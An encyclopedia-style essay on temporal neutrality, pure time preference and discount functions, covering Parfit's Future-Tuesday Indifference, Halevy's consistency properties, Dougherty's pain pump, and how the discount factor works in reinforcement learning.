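# Temporal neutrality, time preference and discounting in artificial agents

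## What are temporal neutrality, time preference and discounting?

Temporal neutrality means giving equal weight to equally good or bad outcomes regardless of when they occur. An agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, departs from it when an outcome's timing alone changes how much weight the agent gives that outcome. Philosophers since Plato have debated whether such departures are irrational. Economists have studied the mathematical form of the departure and whether an agent that departs in that way can keep to its own plans. Their standard formula also appears in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial, error and reward.

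Suppose someone is offered a choice between $90 today and $100 in a year, and takes the $90. We can infer very little about her attitude to time from that choice alone.

### Reasons to prefer the sooner benefit

Someone who prefers $90 now to $100 next year may be worried about risk. If she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the payer will default, the promised $100 is worth $85 to her on average, which is less than $90 in hand. She may also be able to earn interest. A savings account that pays 12 per cent would turn her $90 into $100.80 by next year, which is more than she would get by waiting. Or she may expect to be much richer next year, in which case an extra dollar will benefit her less then than it does now.

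The chooser herself may also change. Her tastes may shift, so that the money buys her less enjoyment, or she may doubt that the person who collects the $100 will be fully her. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the psychological links between a person now and the same person later (plans, loves, ideals) weaken with time, and that it can't be irrational to care less about a future self when fewer of those links survive. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, regard this as the most compelling argument for favouring the present. The only study they knew of that looked for this pattern in people found no relation between how steeply people discounted money and how stable they judged their own identity to be. That result isn't evidence against Parfit's claim, which is about what is rational rather than how people behave.

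Pure time preference is whatever preference remains when all of these reasons are removed, so that an outcome is weighted by its time alone. Money is a poor test for it. A better test would offer her an hour of some pleasure today or a slightly more intense hour of the same pleasure next year, with both equally certain and her tastes and circumstances unchanged. If she still prefers the weaker hour because it comes sooner, she has a pure time preference.

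Much of the economic literature conflates time discounting with time preference. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for the wish to have utility (roughly, well-being) sooner. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, the philosopher Podgorski makes much the same distinction, since nobody disputes that it is rational to prefer dinner tonight to a voucher for a restaurant that may have closed by next year. He also excludes the wish for a life that improves over time. Someone with this wish cares about the order of events, but arguably because they want their life to have a certain shape and not because they are attached to particular times.

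### Nearness, pastness and dates

Near bias is caring more about the near future than about the distant future. Future bias is caring more about future experiences than about past ones. Parfit illustrated future bias with a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. The patient either had a long and very painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter one tomorrow. Some people in that position would hope they had had the longer operation, because it would be over. A person can have one bias without the other. For example, someone might care equally about every future day and still be relieved when a pain is past. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) prefers the labels "future discounting" and "past discounting", because the word "bias" suggests a fault.

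Near bias is a delay-based preference, meaning that the weight an agent gives an outcome depends on how far the outcome is from the present. A concert on 1 January 2030 is three years away in January 2027 and one year away in January 2029, so a near-biased agent gives it more weight in 2029, even though its date has not changed.

A calendar-based preference gives dates weights that stay the same whenever the agent deliberates. The economist Robert Strotz, writing about discounting in the 1950s, gave the example of wanting champagne on one's birthday. Most philosophers would call that preference impure, since the birthday matters to the drinker for reasons other than the date itself. Podgorski gives a pure case, in which a character named Garfield hates pain on Mondays. Garfield's Monday pains feel no worse than other pains, yet he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday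 than the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. In Parfit's better-known example, Future-Tuesday Indifference, a person does not care about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays, so the preference depends on both the day of the week and whether that day is in the past or future.

The difference between delays and dates makes the phrase "temporal neutrality" slightly ambiguous. Callender points out that its defenders, from Adam Smith to John Rawls, move between two claims: that an outcome's distance from the present doesn't matter, and that its position in the sequence of dates doesn't matter. He thinks the first is the more natural reading. On that reading, a steady form of discounting counts as neutral, because an agent can apply it without caring where "now" falls. But he grants that a stronger version,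 which gives outcomes equal weight regardless of when they occur, would rule out discounting altogether.

### Two discount functions

A discount function gives the weight of an outcome at each delay or date. In the model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, an agent values a plan by taking the utility it expects in each period, multiplying it by the weight for that period, and adding up the results. Samuelson's weights follow exponential discounting, in which each further unit of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. With delay D and a factor γ, the weight is

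w(D) = γ^D, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ)

and ρ is the discount rate. A rate of about 11 per cent a year corresponds to γ = 0.9. Setting γ = 1 gives every delay a weight of 1, which is neutrality.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones. Its simplest form is

w(D) = 1/(1 + kD)

where a larger k makes the curve steeper. If γ is 0.9 a year and k is 0.25, the weights are as follows.

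| Delay in years | Neutral | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Hyperbolic: factor for one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The hyperbolic discounter is less patient than the exponential one at first and more patient later, with the curves crossing between years 14 and 15, so it makes little sense to ask which is more short-sighted overall. The more important difference, shown in the last column, is how much each further year of waiting reduces a reward's value. The reduction is always 10 per cent for the exponential discounter, but for the hyperbolic discounter it falls from 20 per cent for the first year to 2 per cent for the fifty-first.

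Psychologists and economists turned to hyperbolic curves because people's discount rates seemed to fall as the delay grew. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. The evidence that rates keep falling at longer delays is weaker, because the decline disappeared when Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across many studies and left out those with horizons of a year or less. Since Thaler asked about money, his rates measure time discounting in the broad sense, which includes risk and any other reason to value later money less.

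Many economists use quasi-hyperbolic discounting as a simpler substitute for hyperbolic discounting. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies every future weight by a constant β, less than 1. The weight therefore falls by a larger proportion between now and the next period than between later consecutive periods, where the proportion is constant.

### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

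A discount function describes an agent at one moment. To find out whether the agent will keep to its plans, one has to compare its preferences at different moments, and here three properties are easy to confuse. The economist Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines them separately. Write (x, s) ~ₜ (y, r) when an agent deliberating at date t is indifferent between getting x at date s and getting y at date r. Each property then requires one indifference to hold exactly when another does, for all dates t and t′ and all delays a and b:

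- Stationarity: (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) exactly when (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ (y, t′ + b). Delaying both options equally leaves their ranking unchanged, while the moment of deliberation stays where it was.
- Time invariance: (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) exactly when (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ′ (y, t′ + b). The options and the moment of deliberation move together, so the ranking depends on delays and not on today's date.
- Dynamic consistency, which Halevy calls time consistency: (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) exactly when (x, t + a) ~ₜ′ (y, t + b). The options keep their dates and only the moment of deliberation moves. An agent with this property confirms its earlier plans when it has learned nothing new.

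Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency imply the third. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an agent is indifferent between $90 at once and $100 a year later. Time invariance requires it to be indifferent on 1 January 2037 between $90 that day and $100 a year later. Dynamic consistency requires its preference between those two payments to be the same in 2027 as in 2037. So in 2027 it must also be indifferent between $90 in ten years and $100 in eleven, as stationarity requires. The other two implications follow from chaining the same equivalences in a different order.

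It follows that an agent can have all three properties, exactly one, or none, but never exactly two.

| Agent | Weight of an outcome | Stationary | Time-invariant | Dynamically consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 1 at every date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential discounter, fixed γ | γ^D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay-based hyperbolic discounter | 1/(1 + kD), with D measured afresh from each present | No | Yes | No |
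| Agent with fixed calendar weights | One weight per date, never revised | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
| Exponential discounter whose γ changes from year to year | γ^D, with this year's γ | Yes | No | No |

The exponential discounter passes every test because the date of evaluation cancels out when it compares outcomes. Seen from date t, an outcome at date s has weight γ^(s − t). The ratio of that weight to the weight of an outcome at date r is γ^(s − r), which doesn't depend on t. So although the agent discounts by delay, a fixed list of weights on dates could produce the same rankings. The table's entry for calendar weights is "generally no" because an agent whose calendar weights fall by the same factor every year is an exponential discounter.

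With the hyperbolic curve, the delay shared by two rewards does not cancel out when an agent compares them. At k = 0.25, the agent prefers $100 in eleven years to $90 in ten, because the extra year lowers a reward's value by only 7 per cent. Ten years later, the same extra year lowers it by 20 per cent, so the agent takes the $90. This change is called a preference reversal.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that the shape of a hyperbolic discount curve is not enough to make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. He takes the weights from 1/(1 + 0.1t), which fall from 1 through 0.91 and 0.83 to 0.63 at year six, and assigns them to calendar years. An agent that keeps each year's weight fixed never changes its mind. Its plans become inconsistent only if it restarts the curve from each new present. Rasmusen gives the example of a father who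 plans for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10 per cent until 2015 and 5 per cent after that, because he expects her to grow more patient. His plans stay consistent, but they would not if every year he applied the 10 per cent rate to the next seven years.

The last row of the table covers a case that Frederick and colleagues put in a footnote. An agent may apply a constant discount rate to all future delays at any given time, and still be inconsistent because that rate later changes. With γ = 0.95, it plans to wait three years for $100 rather than take $90 in two. If γ drops to 0.8 the next year, it switches to the $90.

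Halevy also measured the three properties in students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and various amounts in a week, and between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 41 satisfied all three properties and 24 satisfied none. Another 25 were only stationary, 15 only consistent and 12 only time-invariant. Only 3 of those 12 showed the textbook hyperbolic pattern, too impatient about the present but otherwise unchanged. These are small sums over short delays, and some students may have been short of cash in one of the weeks. But a survey of preferences on a single day would have missed the inconsistency of the 25 students who were only stationary.

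An agent can violate time invariance, as Halevy defines it, even if its basic tastes do not change. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not two days running. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She knows she will drink wine in nine days, so she wants none in ten. Her basic tastes stay the same and her future self will agree with her about day ten, yet her preferences violate both stationarity and Halevy's invariance. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result tacitly assumes separability across time, meaning that the value of a good on one day doesn't depend on what happens on the days around it. Halevy denies imposing any such restriction. Schwarz seems right about the wine, so a failure of stationarity need not indicate any time preference.

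### Reward, policy, return and γ

In reinforcement learning, an AI system takes actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores each step. Its policy is the rule that assigns actions (or probabilities of actions) to the situations it may face. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of present and future rewards, which usually has the form

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

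where γ is the discount factor, the number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The formula is Samuelson's, but its standing is different. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, economists treat the discount factor as a fact about what an agent prefers, whereas engineers often treat it as a setting to tune, partly because it keeps endless sums finite.

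### Instrumental and substantive rationality

Whether any of these agents is irrational depends on the standard of rationality. Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends the agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and notes that some philosophers think it is all there is to practical rationality. Substantive rationality is a more demanding standard, under which some ends are irrational however well the agent pursues them.

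Philosophers often draw a related contrast between being coherent and responding correctly to reasons. *Structural Rationality* (2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the stock example of a person who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on it. We can tell that she is incoherent without knowing whether the groceries are worth buying. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race may be coherent, so to criticise him we have to say that there are strong reasons against the bet. Some philosophers do not accept this division, and either reserve the word "rationality" for coherence or try to reduce one side to the other.

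Dynamic consistency seems to be a requirement of coherence, although philosophers dispute whether attitudes held at different times have to cohere. A requirement to give all times equal weight goes beyond coherence, since Garfield's dislike of Monday pain contradicts nothing else he wants. For artificial agents, this distinction bears on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality, so the thesis leaves open whether some of those goals would be substantively irrational.

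## Does rationality require equal concern for all times?

Garfield is irrational for hating Monday pain only if rationality limits what people may care about, as well as requiring their aims to fit together. Several of the best-known moral philosophers have held that rationality does limit how people may care about different times.

### The case for neutrality

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's feelings next year should matter to her as much as her feelings next minute, if she could be equally sure of both. John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism, agreed. In the passages that Żuradzki quotes in *Time-biases and Rationality*, Rawls grants that a nearer benefit may count for more because it is more certain, or because our capacity to enjoy things will change, but he denies that a "mere difference of location in time" is a reason for caring more. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal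 Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, describes this as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. He also thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong to regard neutrality as common sense, since most people have strong preferences that conflict with it.

Rawls adds a separate demand, that the importance we give to each part of our lives should not change over time. Garfield meets this demand because he gives Mondays the same extra weight whenever he deliberates, but he doesn't give every day equal weight.

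David Brink, a more recent defender of neutrality, holds that the timing of goods and harms matters only if it affects the value of the whole life. As Dougherty points out in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), someone can accept this and still think a life that rises from disgrace to honour is better than one that falls from honour to disgrace. But Brink rules out caring about where events stand in relation to the present.

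Podgorski, adapting an argument by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, sets out the main case for neutrality roughly as follows.

1. At any given time, a rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. If two experiences differ only in when they happen, the difference between them is arbitrary.
3. An agent with a pure time preference responds to that difference.
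4. So an agent with a pure time preference is irrational.

Brink also appeals to compensation. When someone suffers today so that she can benefit next year, the benefit makes up for her loss, but it wouldn't if it went to another person.

1. It is rational to accept a cost when the person who bears it gets a larger benefit in return.
2. Within a single life, the person who makes the sacrifice is also the person who benefits, however long the wait.
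3. So a rational person accepts a smaller loss at one time for a larger gain at another, whatever the times are.

### Do basic preferences need reasons?

Podgorski points out that people who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla have a reason, which is that they enjoy it more. Their preference is therefore not a counterexample to the premise that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences, though it may look like one because nobody thinks they need a reason for it. Garfield has no such reason to prefer pain on Tuesdays, because his Monday pains feel no worse.

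David Hume rejected the premise. He held that a preference can be criticised if it rests on a false belief or if the agent chooses ineffective means to satisfy it, but that a basic preference needs no further justification. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". He still thought near bias was a fault and, as Żuradzki notes, called it a natural infirmity. So a follower of Hume can regret being near-biased and take steps against it without thinking it irrational.

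Sullivan regards the ban on arbitrary preferences as an elementary consistency requirement that a Humean would have to accept. Podgorski disagrees, and he seems right. Someone has conflicting preferences if she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. But preferring apples to oranges for no reason involves no such conflict, so the only possible objection is that the preference lacks a reason.

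Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson, as Podgorski describes their view, also reject the premise, but they don't go as far as Hume. They accept that there are reasons for and against desires, but think that some desires have neither and are permissible by default. Morality often works this way too, since we may do something if there is no moral reason for or against it.

The premise that timing is arbitrary can also be challenged. If people have a reason to prefer whatever better satisfies their desires, then Garfield has a reason to prefer pain on Tuesday, because he desires not to have pain on Mondays. This follows from two fairly common views, that we have reason to pursue our own good and that our good consists in getting what we want, though it looks like cheating because the preference creates its own justification. To block the argument, a defender of neutrality has to hold that what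 is good for people is largely independent of what they want, and that rational preferences must follow what is good for them. Anyone who thinks that rationality is only instrumental will accept neither claim.

The compensation argument has a different weakness. Suppose that someone chooses 8 units of pleasure now over 10 units next year because the 8 units are worth more to her now. We can say that she turned down the larger benefit only if we compare the two without regard to when they occur, and whether she ought to compare them that way is the question in dispute. Asking her to wait isn't unfair to her, since the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit, but this doesn't show that rationality requires her to wait.

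Podgorski makes a similar point about arguments from self-interest. If rationality required people to pursue only their own good, anyone who made sacrifices for other people or for art would be irrational. If rationality requires only some concern for one's own good, Garfield can have that concern and still hate Monday pain.

Sidgwick saw a further difficulty. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick thought we could equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. The natural answer is that the future pleasure will be his. How good that answer is depends on what makes a future person the same person as him, and why being the same person matters.

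### Parfit's argument from connectedness

Derek Parfit thought that two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity, make a person's own future matter to her in a special way. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief, and comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being ten, yet be continuous with the ten-year-old because each year of her life has strong links to the next.

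Parfit concluded that a person can rationally care less about her more distant future, since psychological connectedness is usually weaker over longer periods. If he is right, caring more about next year than about forty years from now is not arbitrary. The degree to which a later benefit compensates for a present sacrifice would also vary, because the person who benefits in forty years is less connected to the person who makes the sacrifice today.

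Parfit's argument doesn't support a pure time preference, because it discounts for the loss of psychological connections. Podgorski imagines someone about to have a severe hormonal disruption that will alter her personality for a week. She will be more like her present self next month than tomorrow, so Parfit's argument would support greater concern for the more distant time.

It is also unclear why weak connections should make pain matter less. Few of us would think it acceptable to let a stranger suffer more because he didn't share our beliefs and values. A defender might reply with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years of happy life, but it would erase her memories and radically change her character. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that taking the treatment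 was rational, because the person who enjoyed those years would be so weakly connected to the patient.

Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment. He suggests that any reluctance may instead come from the patient's wish to spend her remaining time on her current projects and loved ones. To separate the two explanations, he uses a case about pain alone. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. It seems clear that he should choose the one hour. But if weak connections could justify giving up decades of happiness, they should also make two hours of the altered Jekyll's pain count for less than one hour of his own.

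Podgorski discusses a reply to Parfit by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Ahmed grants for the sake of argument that connectedness matters, but argues that it would justify only a form of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation, because different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose that half of a person's memories fade each year but only a tenth of her character traits, and that memories and traits matter equally. If she weights her future well-being by how many connections will survive, she gets the following weights.

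| Delay in years | Memories left | Traits left | Overall weight | Factor for one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

In the first few years she loses mostly memories, which fade quickly. After that, almost all of the remaining connections are traits, which fade slowly, so the last column rises with delay, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter. She now prefers 100 units of well-being in eleven years to 85 units in ten, because the extra year lowers the value by only 10 per cent. If she uses the same weights ten years from now, the extra year will lower it by 30 per cent, and she will prefer the 85. If she starts with the 85, a trader could charge her a fee to swap it for the 100 today and a second fee to swap back in ten years.

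Giving some weight to continuity doesn't make the discount rate constant. Continuity either holds or doesn't, so it acts like a connection that never fades, and the rate falls even further as the delay grows. The rate would be constant only if every kind of connection faded at the same constant speed. Podgorski thinks we can see without doing the mathematics that this won't happen, because a disease such as Alzheimer's can speed up the loss of connections partway through a life.

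Ahmed also has to assume that the person applies the same weights from each new present, a property Halevy calls time invariance. Otherwise, she could avoid the reversal by becoming more patient as she got older. Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory because he doesn't see why the number of years she has lived should affect how much she cares about the next one. Podgorski answers that her growing patience only has to be permissible, so nobody has to show that her age justifies it. He adds, following Richard Pettigrew, that her psychological connections may be closer across some periods than others. That is true, but it doesn't help someone whose mind changes at much the same pace throughout her life. For her, Parfit's argument seems to recommend the exploitable pattern, and she can defend that pattern only by denying that being exploitable is irrational.

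### Would the argument apply to software?

Parfit's argument gives no reason to discount the future to an agent whose psychological connections don't weaken over time. Podgorski makes this point about hypothetical people with strong psychological continuity throughout their lives. It would also apply to a program that kept a complete record of its past and never changed its goals.

The case is different for a language model that keeps no memories between conversations but has the same dispositions in each. If it had some concern for its own future, and memories and dispositions mattered equally, it would give a weight of 1 to the rest of the present conversation and 0.5 to every later one. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and no further decline. The model would give the next two conversations equal weight, but once the first of them began, it would give that one twice the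 weight of the other. Ahmed's objection would then apply to the model as well.

Parfit's argument also applies only to an agent's special concern for itself. Many goals that people might give a program have nothing to do with the program's own future. If its goal is to keep a reservoir full, changes to the program might make it less likely to succeed, but they don't make the water level in fifty years less important to its current goal. Parfit's argument therefore gives the program no reason to discount that level.

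### Future bias and the hospital case

Parfit's hospital case raises a different challenge to neutrality. He imagines being a patient who either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. The surgeon can't use an anaesthetic, because the patient has to cooperate, and afterwards a drug removes the patient's memory of the last few hours. Parfit says he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation, although this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life as a whole.

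Many philosophers think this preference is obviously rational. Podgorski says it would be bizarre for the patient to shrug on hearing that the operation was still to come. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) call it relatively uncontroversial that people have such preferences about pleasure and pain.

The strength of these preferences is less clear. In one experiment reported in *Bias Towards the Future*, most children and about half of adults abandoned them when the past held more pain or pleasure than the future. In another, most participants preferred ten bad events in the past to one in the future, but most also preferred ten good events in the past to one in the future. The first experiment asked people which of two characters they would rather be, and this may have led them to judge each life from the outside.

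*Bias Towards the Future* also describes an argument by Preston Greene and Sullivan, among others, that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too. If a pain's distance in time is no reason to care less about it, then its being in the past seems to be no reason either. On this view, Sidgwick and Rawls's argument leads to full temporal neutrality.

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, gives Parfit's answer to the suggestion that the two biases differ because we can't change the past. If you were certain to be tortured this afternoon and could do nothing about it, you would still be more troubled than if the torture were over.

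Others appeal to the nature of time, saying that past pains are over and done with. Podgorski finds it hard to turn this into an argument. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past and present exist but the future doesn't, it would seem better to have one's pleasures in the past, where they are real. He also imagines a patient who can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. Few people would choose the longer operation just because it happens centuries ago. They seem to care about what comes next in their own experience, whatever its date.

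In a third defence, the philosopher Karhu argues that a person's future states of mind depend on her present ones, while her past states do not. Podgorski accepts that this difference is real but sees no reason why it should affect how much we care about each. A teacher shapes her students' beliefs, as her own teachers shaped hers, but that doesn't make her students' interests more important than her teachers'.

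Greene and Sullivan have a good case that near bias and future bias are either both rational or both irrational. But someone who is sure that the hospital patient is rational could conclude that timing alone can matter, and stop calling near bias irrational.

Greene and Sullivan also argue that future bias leads people to schedule things badly. Suppose Billy doesn't care about past pleasures at all and wants to avoid regret. He can have a whole cookie now or slightly less than a whole one in an hour. If he eats the whole one now, he will soon wish he had waited, because then he would still have a pleasure ahead of him. If he waits, they say, he will never wish he had chosen otherwise. He therefore waits, even though he gets less of the cookie.

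Podgorski answers that Billy would immediately regret deciding to wait, because both cookies are still in the future when he decides and he has chosen the smaller one. If the cookies were the same size, Billy might well wait, but then it is hard to see what would be wrong with waiting.

### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty's *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011) argues that future bias can harm someone who is also averse to risk, though it seems harmless if it affects only what people hope for. The patient in his example will accept a slightly worse average outcome to narrow the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, as people do when they buy insurance.

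On Monday, the patient learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, each equally likely. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three painful hours on Thursday. Every operation leaves her with several days of amnesia, so on Wednesday she won't know whether she had surgery the day before.

On Monday, she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday, she can take another pill that lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late one. The table shows how the choices look to her, in minutes of pain.

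| What she considers | Early course | Late course | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: all pain, no pills | 300 | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| Monday: all pain, with Monday's pill | 271 | 211 | 241 | 60 |
| Wednesday: future pain, with Monday's pill only | 31 | 211 | 121 | 180 |
| Wednesday: future pain, with both pills | 61 | 181 | 121 | 120 |
| Whole week: all pain, with both pills | 301 | 181 | 241 | 120 |

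Monday's pill halves the gap between the two courses but adds one minute of pain on average, which Dougherty stipulates she is willing to accept. By Wednesday, she no longer counts any pain she may have had on Tuesday, so the late course now looks much worse than the early one. She takes the second pill because it narrows that gap without adding to her average pain. Whichever course she is on, she ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills, and she gets no benefit in return. Dougherty calls her a pain pump, and says that she would take the pills even if she knew from the start that she would be offered both.

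A patient who is equally risk-averse but temporally neutral would take Monday's pill and refuse Wednesday's. On Wednesday she still counts Tuesday's pain, so for her the second pill would widen the gap from 60 minutes back to 120.

One reply is that risk aversion is to blame. Insuring money is sensible because each extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have. But Greene and Sullivan argue that twice as much pain is exactly twice as bad, so someone who accepts extra pain to avoid a gamble must be treating twice the pain as more than twice as bad. Podgorski objects that such a person may value every minute of pain correctly and simply dislike gambles.

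*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* gives the better reply that two preferences can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, it may be fine to prefer mince to watermelon, watermelon to cake, or cake to mince, but not to have all three preferences at once. Dougherty's patient would have been safe with either future bias or risk aversion alone. To blame future bias in particular, Dougherty needs the principle that a bad combination must contain a bad member unless we clearly understand why the two clash. The authors see no good reason to accept this principle.

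Phillips argues that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational, whereas both sides assume they must be one or the other. She thinks a preference can be rational or irrational only if the agent can represent both options from the inside, including whatever feature motivates the preference, and she argues that future-biased preferences never meet this condition. If she is right, one could call near bias irrational without judging whether the hospital patient's preference is rational.

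The pain pump improves on the arbitrariness argument by not assuming that basic preferences need reasons, since the patient does worse by her own standards on both Monday and Wednesday. But it shows only that the combination is bad. In his later paper, Dougherty accepts that people may be more confident that future bias is permissible than they are in the premises of any argument against it. He hopes that several arguments together will reduce that confidence.

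### When does ignoring past reward change a choice?

A reinforcement learning agent that maximises its return has an extreme form of future bias, because the return at each step leaves out every reward already received. If the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of its rewards, leaving out past rewards doesn't change what it does. Suppose it has received P so far and expects F₁ from one action and F₂ from another. The totals, P + F₁ and P + F₂, differ by F₁ − F₂ whatever P is.

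This reasoning assumes that the agent learns nothing about P from its choice. Christian Tarsney devised an exception, which Podgorski describes. A demon has given Tim so many electric shocks that Tim has lost count. Tim can now choose to have one more. If he accepts, the demon will send instructions back in time to give him 10,000 earlier shocks, and if he refuses, the instructions will be to give him 10,005. Accepting means 10,001 shocks in total rather than 10,005, but Tim will refuse if he ignores past pain. Tarsney also has a version without time travel, but it works only for people who treat their choices as evidence about what has already happened.

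Past reward also matters if the agent values its total reward in a way that isn't additive. Suppose that its utility is the square root of all the reward it ever earns, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. It knows that it will have earned 100 by the time it has to choose between a sure 13 and an even chance of 30 or 0. Planning ahead, it compares

- the gamble: ½√130 + ½√100 ≈ 10.70
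- the sure reward: √113 ≈ 10.63

and plans to gamble. If it ignores the 100 when the time comes, it compares

- the gamble: ½√30 + ½√0 ≈ 2.74
- the sure reward: √13 ≈ 3.61

and takes the 13. The agent has learned nothing new, and its utility function is still a square root. The reversal happens because the square root is steep near zero, which makes the agent cautious when its total is small, and much flatter around 100. With these numbers, the gamble is better whenever the agent has already earned more than about 15.

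The reversal can make the agent certain to lose reward, by leading it to trade a sure 13 for a sure 8. While it still counts the 100, it will swap the 13 for the gamble. Once it stops counting the 100, it will swap the gamble for the 8, because √8 is about 2.83, which is more than the gamble is then worth to it.

A designer can prevent this by making the reward at each step the change in the square root of the agent's running total. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final square root minus the initial one, so the agent can safely ignore those it has already received. It still has to keep track of its total, because a gain of 30 raises the square root by about 5.5 if the agent has earned nothing so far and by about 1.4 if it has earned 100.

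## Is indifference to future Tuesdays irrational?

Near bias and future bias are so common that people may be reluctant to call them irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described indifference to future Tuesdays, an attitude to time that nobody has. He thought it was plainly irrational, and concluded that some ends are irrational however well a person pursues them.

### Parfit's hedonist

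Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares a great deal about how his future experiences will feel. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar. None of his beliefs, true or false, helps to justify his choice.

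Parfit used this case against followers of Hume, who hold that nobody can criticise a desire unless it involves a mistake in belief or reasoning. He granted that they were right about likes and dislikes. Some people love cold showers and others can't bear the squeak of chalk, and neither group is irrational. But he thought we could criticise someone who knowingly chooses the worse of two pains, unless that person has a purpose, such as doing penance or toughening himself for later. The hedonist has no such purpose. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, quotes Parfit's verdict: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

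Parfit compared the hedonist with two other imaginary characters. One cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about anything later, so he would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks in eleven. The other, a Within-a-Mile Altruist, gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit objected to the arbitrary line, though he didn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community, or even to care about nobody else. He couldn't see how a pain could matter half as much because it will come after 53 weeks and not 52.

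Parfit was more cautious in 1984 about ordinary near bias, which has no such line. He was firmer in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), where he said that if postponing an ordeal will make it worse, the extra delay is no reason to postpone it. He added that Future-Tuesday Indifference is like near bias, only "more obviously arbitrary".

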